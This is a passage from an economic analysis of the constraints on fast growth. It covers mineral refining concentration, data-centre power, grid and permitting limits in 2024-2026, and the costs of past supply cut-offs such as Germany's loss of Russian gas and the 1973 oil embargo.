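The column on foreign ore is a rough counterpart to the American one. For most materials it compares China's share of mining with its share of refining. If Chinese mines produce at most 8% of the world's cobalt and Chinese refineries process 76%, then, ignoring scrap, at least 89% of what the refineries use must come from abroad. For copper, *CHARTS: US copper glut hides refining crunch* reports a direct estimate by the research firm Benchmark Mineral Intelligence that mines and scrap could meet 40% of Chinese demand and 146% of American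 demand.

The United States has more raw copper than it uses but imports 57% of its refined copper. It exports nearly half of its mined concentrate, largely because it has too few smelters. China is short of ore for most of these metals, but its firms own many mines abroad and about three-quarters of Indonesia's nickel refining capacity.

### Why refining is more concentrated than mining

No country mines as much as a quarter of the world's copper, but China smelts about half of it. USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* lists one chromite mine in China and 29 plants that make ferrochromium, the alloy used in stainless steel. It also lists 11 bismuth plants there but no bismuth mines. Cobalt mining, by contrast, is as concentrated as cobalt refining. Langford, writing in the trade press, reports that the Democratic Republic of Congo mines about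 76% of the world's cobalt and refines almost none. Across the main energy minerals, the largest refining country's share averaged 70% in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026*.

Refineries tend to be in manufacturing countries, which already have the engineers, the power supply and the customers. Plants there can also afford the extra equipment that recovers by-products, as USGS points out. IEA estimates that refineries outside the leading country cost from 20% to over 150% more to build and about 50% more to run. Some of the machines are also hard to buy, since only one or two firms make the specialised equipment for ultra-pure gallium, and only one firm outside China supplies a key machine for high-performance magnets, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price.

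Smelters outside China are also losing money. Mining companies normally pay smelters a fee to process their concentrate, but the benchmark fee for copper fell to zero in 2026. The IEA estimates China's share of copper smelting capacity at 50%, up from about 15% in 2005. If smelters elsewhere close, the countries they operate in also lose tellurium, germanium and other by-products.

Trade figures can hide dependence on a mineral's producer, because they record the last country to ship a material. USGS's *Rare Earths* (2026) reports that the rare earths the United States imports from Estonia, Japan and Malaysia come from ores and chemicals produced in Australia, China and elsewhere. China's share of American gallium imports fell from about 38% in 2022 to under 5% in 2025, but most of the other suppliers recycle waste from chip factories. *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium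 Problem*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces that recycled gallium back to Chinese producers.

Substituting aluminium for copper can replace one import dependence with another. The United States imports refined copper mainly from Chile, Canada, Peru and Mexico, while its leading foreign suppliers of aluminium are Canada, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The Middle East supplied just under 20% of American aluminium before fighting there forced several smelters to cut output in 2026.

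### How long new supply takes

A large mine commonly takes more than fifteen years from discovery to first production. Exploration, studies, permits and finance take most of that time, and planning and building the mine take four or five years. Refineries are faster to build. Chinese firms have completed some nickel plants in Indonesia in about two years, though plants elsewhere often take longer to build and to reach the purity their customers need.

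An automated economy could skip most of the exploration by opening known deposits, and a determined government could issue permits quickly. But if demand doubled every year and mines took only five years to build, the mines begun today would have to raise capacity to 32 times its present level. The Resolution deposit in Arizona, found in 1995, could supply a quarter of American copper demand for years but has yet to produce any copper.

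Mining can grow quickly when prices are high and deposits are known. World lithium output rose from about 6,100 tonnes in 1994, not counting American production, to 290,000 in 2025, doubling every five or six years. USGS reports a rise of 31% in 2025, a rate that would double output in about two and a half years. Rare earth output doubled about every twelve years over the same three decades.

World copper mine output has grown much more slowly. It rose about 1% in 2025, held back by falling ore grades and accidents at large mines, according to JM Financial Services' *World Copper mine output up 1% in 2025, refined production gains 4.2%* (2026). Crux Investor's *ICSG's Confirmed Copper Surplus Diverges From Bullish Prices* reports that mine output then fell 1.9% in the first five months of 2026, while refined output rose about 3%. The IEA expects mines now operating or planned to fall about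 25% short of copper demand in 2035, even with ordinary economic growth.

If the United States holds about a fifth of the world's copper in use, duplicating everything it has built would take about 160 million tonnes. *Copper Basic Statistics*, an unofficial table of the Survey's figures by tas, puts American reserves at 47 million tonnes and Chinese reserves at 41 million. Industry could expand without duplicating every house, so it might need less. But even a quarter of the 160 million tonnes, spread over the four years that Binder allows for the first doubling of electricity, would be 10 million tonnes a year, which is ten times what American mines produce and more than 40% of world output. The country would have to use much more aluminium, import most of the world's spare copper, or grow more slowly.

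### Scrap and the seabed

Recycling now provides about 10% of the supply of the main energy minerals, and the IEA thinks this share could approach 20% by 2040 under present policies. Scrap would help a fast-growing economy more if its equipment were short-lived. If solar panels lasted one year and the fleet doubled annually, last year's panels could provide up to half of the metal for the new fleet. The country would also need recycling plants, and China has about 90% of the world's capacity for recovering materials from used batteries.

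The deep seabed is the largest untouched source of several metals. In the Clarion–Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico, nodules, which are potato-sized lumps of metal-rich rock, lie on the sea floor at depths of four to six kilometres. A vehicle can suck them up and pump them to a ship without drilling or blasting. They hold an estimated 270 million tonnes of nickel and 50 million of cobalt, compared with land reserves of about 140 million and 11 million. They also hold 230 million tonnes of copper, less than a third of what a second copy of today's economy would need.

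A country can mine the seabed in its own waters. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea puts mining beyond national waters under the International Seabed Authority, which has granted exploration contracts but by 2025 had not agreed rules for extraction. No company had mined the deep seabed commercially by then. The United States never ratified the convention, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under a 1980 American law. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for one within days. The Authority holds that no country may authorise mining beyond national waters on its own. Even with a permit, the company would need a refinery for the nodules.

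### Does an input worth 1% of output matter?

Binder argues that mining costs matter little because they are a small share of output, and American figures support this. The United States mined $112 billion worth of nonfuel minerals in 2025, or 0.4% of GDP, and a third of that was crushed stone, sand and gravel. The IEA calculates that tripling the price of rare earths would add 0.1% to the cost of a car. Copper makes up 10 to 15% of the price of transformers and power cables, so tripling its price would raise theirs by 20 to 30%. That would burden an economy rapidly expanding its grid, but it would not stop the expansion.

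Critics reply that a material's share of costs does not measure what happens when the material is missing. The IEA estimates that full enforcement of China's export controls on rare earths would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. This is an upper bound on the loss because it counts the whole value of the affected products, and manufacturers would draw on stocks, redesign some products and save scarce metal for the most valuable uses. But the harm can be much larger than the cost of the metal. When China restricted exports of heavy rare earths in 2025, some carmakers cut production or stopped for a time, although rare earths make up less than 1% of a car's value.

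One test of the two positions is what buyers could do within a year. Copper buyers could switch to aluminium in many products and offer higher prices to any of a dozen producing countries, so Binder's approach works fairly well for copper. It works less well for dysprosium, where the alternatives are weaker magnets or redesigned motors, and for gallium, where nearly all new supply comes from one country. European prices of both have risen to about five times the Chinese price, but this has not brought in enough new supply to close the gap.

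Some inputs that seem irreplaceable are needed by only one design. For example, one type of electrolyser, a machine that makes hydrogen from water, needs about 400 kilograms of iridium per gigawatt. The world produces seven or eight tonnes of iridium a year, enough for under 20 gigawatts of this type, but an older type needs none.

A low price also makes a material cheap to stockpile. If use doubles every year, a stock equal to seven years of present use lasts three years. American imports of gallium metal were worth about $15 million in 2025, so seven years of imports at that level would cost about $105 million, or roughly half a billion dollars if the price rose fivefold. For 11 high-risk materials, the IEA estimates that stockpiling would cost all countries outside the dominant supplier a net total of under $900 million a year. A government would have to buy before supply was cut off,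 and in such small markets large purchases would attract attention.

Stockpiled metal is of limited use to a country that cannot process it. In 2025, American firms spent about eight times as much on imported gallium arsenide wafers as on gallium metal. A stockpile of dysprosium is no help without a magnet factory. Outside the leading producer, mines could supply nearly 50,000 tonnes of rare earths a year by 2035, but planned refineries could separate less than 40,000 and planned magnet factories could use only about 18,000.

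The IEA estimates that building alternative supply chains for magnet rare earths would cost about $60 billion, or 0.2% of annual US GDP. It expects this to take a decade, during which an economy doubling every year would grow a thousandfold.

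## Observed limits on the AI build-out, 2024 to 2026

Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that the power AI data centres require has roughly doubled every year, which is faster than any country's output grows. Data centre builders now need land, water, electricity and heavy equipment, and the delays they have faced show which supplies fall behind first.

### How much electricity data centres use

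The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the electricity consumption of all data centres at 485 TWh in 2025, up 17% from 2024. Data centres built for AI used 50% more electricity than in 2024, a rate that doubles consumption in about 20 months. The agency expects the total for all data centres to reach 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of world electricity demand. China's electricity output grew in 2025 by nearly as much as the world's data centres consumed that year.

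Data-centre electricity use is concentrated in a few places. The United States accounted for 45% of it in 2024, China for 25% and Europe for 15%, according to the IEA, and nearly half of American data-centre capacity is in five regional clusters. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* (McGeady, 2025) cites a national laboratory's estimate that data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023. An Axios item reposted by Progressive Review (2026) gives the IEA's forecast that American demand will grow 2% a year to 2030, with data centres responsible for about half of the growth. That is about 45 TWh of extra data-centre demand a year, a little over a third of what American power plants added in 2025.

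Ostrovsky projects that American AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts (GW) by the end of the decade if the trend continues. If they ran constantly at that power, they would use 876 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, nearly as much as the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use. The IEA, however, thinks equipment shortages have made the fastest near-term scenarios less likely.

The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but newer uses can offset these savings. Agents that work through long tasks, for example, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query.

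### Waiting for a connection

Before a power plant or data centre can join an American grid, the grid's operator simulates power flows at peak demand, works out which lines would overload and estimates the cost of upgrading them. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* reports that the median wait to connect a power plant rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023.

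Grid operators mostly process connection requests in order of arrival and charge little for them. Developers therefore file requests for projects that have no customer, or for the same project in several places, and they have withdrawn 72% of all requests made since 2000. A withdrawal can force the operator to redo its studies for the projects behind it in the queue. In one extreme case, a wind farm's bill for grid upgrades rose from $33.5 million to $99 million after a new study, when the farm was already running.

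Texas connects power plants faster because it lets them start before grid upgrades are finished if they agree to cut output when the lines are full. Other grids offer a similar arrangement, but most developers refuse it because they would lose the payments plants receive for being available at peak times.

Some data centres have avoided the wait by generating their own power. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened its Memphis data centre in 2024, the grid could reportedly supply only 8 megawatts, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. Ostrovsky credits xAI with bringing a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. The turbines also polluted nearby neighbourhoods, where University of Tennessee researchers found spikes in nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease.

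### Turbines, transformers and memory chips

Gas turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, according to the IEA, and Energy Intelligence's *US Grid Constraints Dent Data Center Demand Outlook* describes a backlog of several years. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, forecast that American builders would add less than 10 GW of gas capacity a year in 2026 and 2027.

*The Rise of AI*, from the National Center for Energy Analytics, estimates that the United States will need 75 to 100 GW of new generation by 2030, mostly from gas, because nuclear plants and long power lines take five to ten years. If gas has to supply all of it and builders add 20 GW by the end of 2027, they would need to add 18 to 27 GW in each of the next three years, about two to three times the earlier pace.

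A data centre that generates its own power from gas, with no grid to fall back on, needs spare turbines. The IEA calculates that developers must install 30% to 70% more capacity than they use. Its satellite tracking shows that developers have begun clearing land or building at about a fifth of the planned American on-site gas projects. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas capacity to power data centres worldwide by 2030.

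Transformers, which change the voltage between power lines and users, are also scarce. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large one at 128 weeks in mid-2025. The IEA also reports a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027.

### What power costs

PJM, which runs the grid for 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois, holds auctions in which electricity suppliers pay power plants to be available at peak times. Works in Progress reports that the total cost rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year. The magazine attributes much of the rise to the queue of projects waiting to connect to the grid, and calculates that the cost would have been 63% lower if PJM had connected 30% of the renewable projects that had waited five years or more.

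Ostrovsky reports that wholesale power prices in PJM's region were 76% higher in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. Some observers blamed PJM's forecasts instead. Prices rose much less in Texas, which has also attracted many data centres but relies less on forecasts to set prices. Between 2020 and 2025, prices rose less than the national average in several states with many data centres, including Virginia, because a grid with spare capacity can spread its fixed costs over more customers.

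The cost has therefore risen sharply in one large region but not everywhere. Even there, it is a small problem for AI companies but a larger one for households, who pay for the same grid.

### The Texas pause

Texas had the fastest-growing data-centre market in the country when Governor Greg Abbott paused new data-centre grid connections on 3 August 2026. Companies had asked the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, for 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). The state's record peak demand, set less than two weeks before the pause, was 91 GW (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*). In October 2025, data centres had been seeking about 144 GW.

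Abbott ordered ERCOT and the state's utility commission to audit every data centre that wanted to connect. Developers had to disclose who owned and financed each project, what public money it received, how much power and water it would use, how much of its own power it would generate, and what it would do about noise and traffic. Regulators were to refuse a connection to any project that did not comply. Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that the state had previously asked 377 data-centre firms about water and power, and only 28 had replied.

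The order did not cover projects that generated their own power or those outside ERCOT's territory, such as those in El Paso. ERCOT also postponed its first joint study of how much power it could give each large project. *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026) reports that officials were concerned the pause could affect their long-term demand forecast.

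On 21 September Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits, which also covered projects with their own generators. In October campaign groups noticed that some permits were still going through, and the environmental agency then suspended them and shut down its automated filing system, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. On 3 November Abbott lost his re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a longer halt. The agency resumed normal permit reviews on 16 November. Kern (2026) reports in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze* that the first permit appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project.

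According to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026), 95% of the projects in ERCOT's audit had answered its 250-plus questions by 3 December, but only six of more than 400 had agreed to let the state publish their answers. ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December and present it a week later.

Much of the 474 GW was never likely to be built. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the utility commission, had said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". A 2025 state law already required developers to prove that they control a site, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and disclose duplicate requests. The queue was therefore poor evidence of a shortage, but the pause still delayed real projects by at least four months. It also made on-site gas more attractive, so some developers left the grid queue and joined the one for turbines.

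### Refusals over water and land

In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing a desert site of about 1.2 square kilometres, where the developer Beale Infrastructure planned a data-centre campus called Project Blue. Annexation would have allowed the city to supply the campus with cooling water. Most of it would have been treated wastewater, but the campus would have used drinking water until the developer built a pipeline. Many residents opposed using the water in a desert and feared higher electricity bills.

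After the council's refusal, Beale kept the site, which was in the surrounding county, outside the council's authority. It changed the design to a closed cooling system that gives off its heat to the air. This needs very little water but more electricity, which added to the power bill. State regulators approved the project's power contract that December.

Objections have had less effect elsewhere. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that activists near the SpaceX site in southern Texas argued that the data centres planned there would "use up water", but the state issued the permit.

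A developer turned away by one town can try another, unless too many refuse at once. IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* reports that New York began a year-long halt in July 2026. DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* reports that in September, while Texas was holding up grid connections, Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, voted to pause new applications. The United States has plenty of land for data centres, but they are concentrated where fibre-optic cables, power lines and customers already are, and a few governments control those places.

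### Does power limit the United States?

China is adding power capacity much faster than the United States. *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*, a Tech Trenches blog post, reports that China added 434 GW of wind and solar in 2025, while the United States added 53 GW of large power plants of all kinds. The comparison is rough because the American figure omits rooftop panels and the Chinese figure omits coal, gas and nuclear plants. It also overstates the gap because wind and solar run only part of the time. Measured by electricity generated, China added about four times as much as the United States in 2025.

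In Fortune (2025), David Fishman, an analyst of China's power industry, attributes the difference between China and the United States to planning. China builds power plants and lines ahead of demand, while American projects depend on private investors. Those investors want their money back in three to five years, but a power project can take a decade to build and pay off.

The podcast host Patel interviewed Casey Handmer, who runs a company that makes synthetic fuel from solar power, in *China is killing the US on energy* (August 2025). Patel argued that if AI becomes an industrial race, China should win by default because it makes 20 times as many solar panels a year as the United States. Patel added that China could restrict exports of panels and batteries, just as the United States restricts exports of chips.

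Handmer disagreed. He thought American solar manufacturing was about five years behind and could catch up in about two if someone paid for it. He saw chips as the real bottleneck and thought the price of power would matter little to data centres. In his example, an AI subscriber paying $100 a month uses about 10 cents of electricity, so if power became 100 times as expensive, the bill would rise to about $110.

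A December 2025 newsletter in Epoch AI's *AI energy use* collection argues that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Ostrovsky, also writing for Epoch, says this is mainly because power costs little compared with chips, so companies that can afford the chips can also pay extra for electricity or generate it themselves. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* estimates that generation is about 7% of a data centre's cost. Paying double for 100 GW of gas plants would cost an extra $100 billion, equal to 20 years of investment by the firms that make the turbines.

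Data centres could also use the grid's idle capacity, since grids are large enough for a few hours of extreme demand and have plenty to spare the rest of the year. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that American grids could take on 76 GW of new data centres if these cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, the equivalent of shutting down for about 22 hours. He notes that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy.

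The strongest evidence for Epoch's and Handmer's view is that China has more than twice as much electricity as the United States, but its data centres used only a little over half as much in 2024. Something other than power must be limiting China, and chips are the obvious candidate because of American export controls. But money has not removed the delays. Patel recalled that memory manufacturers were at first unwilling to expand, which Handmer interpreted as a request for money, and the IEA now reports a shortage of the same kind of memory. Handmer also said that buyers had already reserved nearly all the gas turbines due before 2030, and that a manufacturer who expanded today would see the benefits in three to five years. He forecast that most data centres started in 2027 would run mainly on solar power, but this looks doubtful because developers have so far turned to gas.

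Power is also a smaller share of costs for AI companies than it would be for an automated economy. A chip worth tens of thousands of dollars uses a few hundred dollars of electricity a year. An aluminium smelter spends roughly a third of its costs on power and could not pay several times the usual price. China's larger electricity supply would matter much more in a contest to make the most metal and machinery.

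Amory Lovins (2025), an energy-efficiency expert at Stanford, doubts that the demand will appear and warns of an "electricity bubble" in which utilities and investors waste hundreds of billions of dollars on power plants and data centres. He recalls that in 1999 the American coal industry claimed information technology would need half the nation's electricity by 2020. Data centres used 4.4% of the nation's electricity in 2023. Beyond Nuclear International's *Global nuclear power in a good year* (2025), which carries the press release for his essay, adds that American electricity use fell in 2023 and rose only 2% in 2024.

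Those last figures are out of date, because American generation has since grown faster. But growth remains uneven. *My keynote address for the Ohio Manufacturers' Association* (Koomey, 2026) shows that only one of Ohio's four main utility areas has seen significant growth since 2019. Lovins's warning applies well to connection queues, as Texas discovered, and to forecasts by companies that want something from the government. For example, Anthropic estimated in 2025 that American AI would need at least 50 GW by 2028, in a report asking for faster permits. The warning applies less well to the IEA, whose projection for 2025 was about right.

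Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential* (2026) points out that customers pay for power plants nobody needs if forecasts of data center growth are too high, and risk blackouts if they are too low. Turbines are also in short supply partly because manufacturers fear a bubble, in which demand would vanish before a new factory had paid for itself.

### Data centres abroad

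A country can indirectly import electricity and land by having its computing done abroad, much as a dry country imports water by buying wheat. The host supplies the land and power, and the results travel by cable. Data centres abroad are the clearest current example of a leader in AI doing this.

American firms were looking abroad by 2024. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, notes that the American-owned firm Scala proposed a 5 GW campus in Brazil to serve AI demand that the United States could not meet. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi. In May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced a planned 5 GW campus on about 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi. G42 is building the first gigawatt for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, and the partners expected to switch on 200 MW of it in 2026.

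At full size and running constantly, the campus would use about 44 TWh a year, or 1% of American generation. Most American computing is still located in the United States. Phillips-Robins, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in June 2026, reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were there in May 2025. But he calls that lead fragile, because limits from the grid, permitting and public opposition are tightening while Gulf states offer energy and capital.

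The United States and the Emirates control different parts of the project. The United States licenses chip exports, so it can refuse new chips and replacements, and the American operators can cut off access to their models and software. Neither the US government nor the operators can easily retrieve machines already installed. The Emirates control the power, cooling and site, and could stop the computers within minutes, but they would struggle to keep such a site up to date without American chips and software. As part of the deal, the Emirates also promised to invest in American data centres, and IFP describes a $30 billion AI infrastructure fund that the asset manager BlackRock planned with an Emirati state investor.

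Operators could easily replace the electricity but not the equipment. Works in Progress puts the cost of Stargate, OpenAI's 1.2 GW campus in Abilene, Texas, at well over $40 billion. At that rate, 5 GW of data centers abroad would place more than $160 billion of buildings and machines under another government's control. In a shutdown, the operators would lose the use of the machines, but they could keep their AI models by storing copies at home.

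The IEA reports that attackers have targeted data centres in conflict zones. Epoch concluded in its April 2026 newsletter on the war in Iran that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the AI build-out, but could slow data-centre construction and interrupt Gulf investment.

### Ceilings, costs and delays

| Observed limit | Kind | What would ease it |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connections | Delay | Faster studies; data centres that switch off at peak times |
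| Gas turbines and transformers | Delay, and rising cost for buyers in a hurry | New factories, in three to five years |
| High-bandwidth memory | Delay | New factories, after 2027 |
| Peak capacity in PJM's region | Rising cost | Connecting the plants already in the queue |
| State and county pauses | Delay | New rules, or a change of government |
| Tucson's refusal of water | Ceiling for one design, rising cost for the developer | Air cooling |

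American data centres are still far from the limits of the country's sunlight, fuel or fresh water, and none of the constraints observed so far applies to the whole country. China's export controls on minerals have also restricted the supply of some components, mostly by delaying them.

The rapid growth of data centres doesn't show that a whole economy could double as fast. AI uses only a few percent of American electricity. If it used 3% and doubled every year, after about five years it would need as much as the whole country now generates. Until then it can use turbine factories and power lines that exist because the rest of the economy needs them, and can outbid other customers for them. If every industry were doubling at once, none could rely on the others in this way. The IEA's modelling covers a much milder case, in which AI raises growth mostly in office work and world energy demand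 in 2035 is 1% to 4% higher than it would otherwise be.

The record might also understate how fast an automated economy would expand, because people still do the building. Dwarkesh Podcast's essay suggests that labour might become the most acute shortage. Robots could ease that shortage and also work in turbine factories. They would do less to shorten the Texas audit or the halt in New York, because the governments there decide how long those last.

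## Earlier supply cut-offs: what they cost and how buyers adapted

Foreign governments can also create shortages, by withholding something another country imports. Several have done so since 1973, and economists have estimated what it cost the buyers. They usually start from a formula:

loss of output ≈ the input's share of spending × the percentage of the input lost

If a country spends 1% of its income on gas and loses a fifth of the gas, its output falls by about 0.2%. Firms buy an input until the last unit is worth only its price, so the price measures what the economy loses when it loses that unit. The economist Charles Hulten proved a general version of this in 1978. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) treats Hulten's result as a long-run one, because it compares the economy before a disruption with the economy after every firm has adjusted. In the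 paper's example, a technology that accounts for a fifth of all spending becomes 10% less productive, and output falls by 2%.

The formula is accurate for small losses. Walmart and the American electricity industry each have sales of about 4% of GDP, so it gives the same cost for losing a third of either, which is hard to believe. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, show what goes wrong. The share of spending that goes to a scarce input rises when buyers can't easily replace it, so each further unit lost costs more than the one before. A better approximation uses the average of the input's share before and after the loss:

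loss of output ≈ ½ × (share before + share after) × the percentage lost

The drawback is that nobody knows the share after the loss until it has happened.

### A small input, easy and hard to replace

Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, work through a 20% cut in an input that accounts for 1% of spending. The table applies their equation to other cuts as well.

| Cut in supply | Elasticity 1 (easy to replace) | Elasticity 0.1 | Elasticity 0.05 | Elasticity 0 (irreplaceable) |
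|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 10% |
| 20% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 20% |
| 30% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 11% | 30% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 18% | 36% | 50% |

If nothing can replace the input, output falls by the same percentage as supply, however little the input costs. Moll and colleagues emphasise how much even a little flexibility helps. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.05, a 20% cut in supply reduces output by 2.7% instead of 20%. Deeper cuts weaken this protection, and when supply is halved, the same elasticity prevents less than a third of the loss that would occur without substitution.

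Measured elasticities are often this low over short periods. Drawing on earlier estimates, Baqaee and Farhi set the elasticity at 0.5 between the supplies a firm buys and its own labour and equipment, and at 0.001 between one kind of supply and another. Firms can replace a supplier more easily than a material, because the supplier's competitors make similar products. Losing one of ten producers therefore does far less harm than losing the whole industry.

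A country is also more flexible than any of its factories. A glassworks may be unable to run without gas, but the country can make less glass, import some and move gas to other uses. Moll and colleagues trace this point to a 1955 paper by Hendrik Houthakker, who showed that an economy can have considerable flexibility even if its individual firms have none.

### Germany without Russian gas

In 2021 Germany bought about 55% of its gas from Russia. Gas supplied more than a quarter of Germany's energy, and the country had no terminal of its own for importing liquefied natural gas by ship. Less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues forecast in *What if?* that losing Russian energy would lower German GDP by between 0.5% and 3% in the short run. The pandemic had lowered it by 4.5% in 2020.

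A model of 40 countries and 30 industries traced a gas shortage through each industry's purchases from the others. The largest loss it calculated was 2.3%, which was rounded up to 3% because the model left out some effects, such as households cutting their other spending when gas bills rise.

Industry leaders expected something much worse. Martin Brudermüller, who ran the chemical company BASF, asked, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" Studies by union and business bodies put the loss at between 6% and almost 13% of GDP. Industry leaders feared that a lack of gas would stop glassmaking, a lack of glass would stop the bottling of medicines, and so on through the economy. Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that it was irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that didn't work.

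The formula with the average share can be used to check the higher forecasts. Gas took about 1.2% of German spending. That share would have had to rise to roughly two-thirds for a 30% cut in gas imports to cost 12% of output. Moll and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original forecast, consider even a 20% share unreasonable.

The government decided to keep buying, so Russia determined when the gas stopped. It cut flows through the Nord Stream 1 pipeline to 40% of capacity in June 2022, then to 20%, and stopped them at the end of August. Explosions ruptured the pipeline four weeks later.

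Between July 2022 and March 2023, Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41% of its usual consumption. Extra imports from other countries replaced 33 of those 41 percentage points, with almost half coming from Norway. Consumption fell by 20%, with industry using 26% less and households 17% less. Together, the extra imports and lower consumption more than covered the loss, so Germany could also put additional gas into storage. Its new LNG terminals supplied only about 3 percentage points because the first did not open until December.

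German GDP grew by nearly 2% over 2022 as a whole, but it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. Energy-intensive industries such as chemicals cut production by close to 20%, while output in the rest of industry barely fell. Customers of these energy-intensive industries bought abroad instead. BASF, for example, made less ammonia in Germany and brought in more from its own plants overseas and from other producers. A study cited by Moll and colleagues found that only 300 products account for about 90% of German industry's gas use, and that most of them are widely traded internationally.

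Germany's gas spending rose from about 1% to 4% of national spending. In the model behind the table, that rise after a 20% cut corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.14 and a loss of 0.5% of output. The estimate is rough because traders' expectations also drove the price, but it suggests that Germany adapted more in a few months than its engineers had thought possible.

Moll and colleagues attribute less than 13% of the gas saved in 2022 to mild temperatures. They add that saving was harder because French reactors were out of service and a drought reduced hydropower, so power stations could not switch away from gas. The government helped by paying households and firms a lump sum based on their past use, which preserved their incentive to save.

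James Hamilton, an economist who has studied oil shocks for decades, agrees in a comment published with the paper that the forecast was largely correct, but he gives a different main reason. Germany had been passing much of its pipeline gas on to its neighbours, so other countries absorbed much of the shock. Its gross imports fell by about 6 billion cubic metres a month, but its net imports fell by only about 2 billion because it exported less. He also objects that the simple model rules out a recession by assuming that workers and machines stay employed.

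The cut-off also hurt buyers outside Europe. European buyers paid extremely high prices to attract LNG cargoes meant for other markets, and Asian LNG imports fell by about 8% that year, though a slow recovery from the pandemic may have contributed.

Moll and colleagues write that, before Russia cut off Germany's gas, fear of losing it made the German government more cautious towards Russia, and that the government's main advisers on the danger were companies that depended on the gas. They calculate that if the supply had stopped in April 2022, before Germany filled its gas stores over the summer, the stores would still have been about 25% full at the end of winter, compared with the actual 65%. After cutting off the gas, Russia lost most of its leverage and its best customers. In 2023, Gazprom, the Russian state gas company, made its first reported annual loss in more than twenty years.

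### The oil embargo of 1973

When Arab oil producers embargoed the United States for supporting Israel in October 1973, they also banned sales to the Netherlands and cut their total output. The bans had little effect, since oil companies sent Arab oil to other countries and non-Arab oil to the two targets. The cut in output hurt every importer. Baqaee and Farhi put the price of a barrel at $3.50 in 1972 and $11 in 1974. In the United States, price controls also caused queues at petrol stations, because prices could not rise enough to bring demand into line with supply.

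The producers gained some political concessions, with Japan and the European Community issuing statements closer to the Arab position within weeks. But the producers lifted the ban on the United States in March 1974 without the full Israeli withdrawal they had demanded. The high oil price outlasted the embargo, and a second round of cuts and the Iranian revolution raised it to $37 a barrel in 1980.

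Crude oil rose from 1.8% of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6% in 1979. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that by 1980 production was 13% below its earlier trend. Multiplying that shortfall by oil's 1972 share of GDP gives a loss of 0.23% of world output. Using the average of the 1972 and 1979 shares gives 0.61%, which is higher because it accounts for how hard oil was to replace.

The recessions were deeper than that. American GDP fell by 2.5% after the first shock, and German GDP fell by 0.9% in 1975. Hamilton argues that motorists could not quickly use less petrol, so they paid more for it and spent less on other things, above all large cars, which left car workers and factories idle. Some economists partly blame central banks, which tightened policy around the same time, and the two causes are hard to separate. Moll and colleagues add that oil takes about twice as large a share of world spending as gas,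 and that price rises reach consumers faster at the pump than through heating bills.

The longer record is more encouraging. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, fit a growth model to American data and find a very low short-run elasticity of substitution between energy and the combination of labour and capital. A lasting fall in the energy used per unit of output therefore has to come mostly from better technology. They find that energy-saving technology took off when the oil shocks hit. Scarcity made it more profitable to invent ways of using less fuel, which made the economy much more flexible in the long run than in the short run.

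The United States burned about 17 million barrels of oil a day in 1973 and about 20 million half a century later, when its economy was more than three times as large. New oil from Alaska and the North Sea also helped buyers adapt. Baqaee and Farhi note that by 1986, thirteen years after the embargo began, the real price of oil had returned to its level before the crisis. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Finite Resources and the World Economy*, find the same pattern in a model of the world economy, where resource prices are volatile in the short run but resources' share of spending is fairly stable in the long run.

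### Japan and rare earths in 2010

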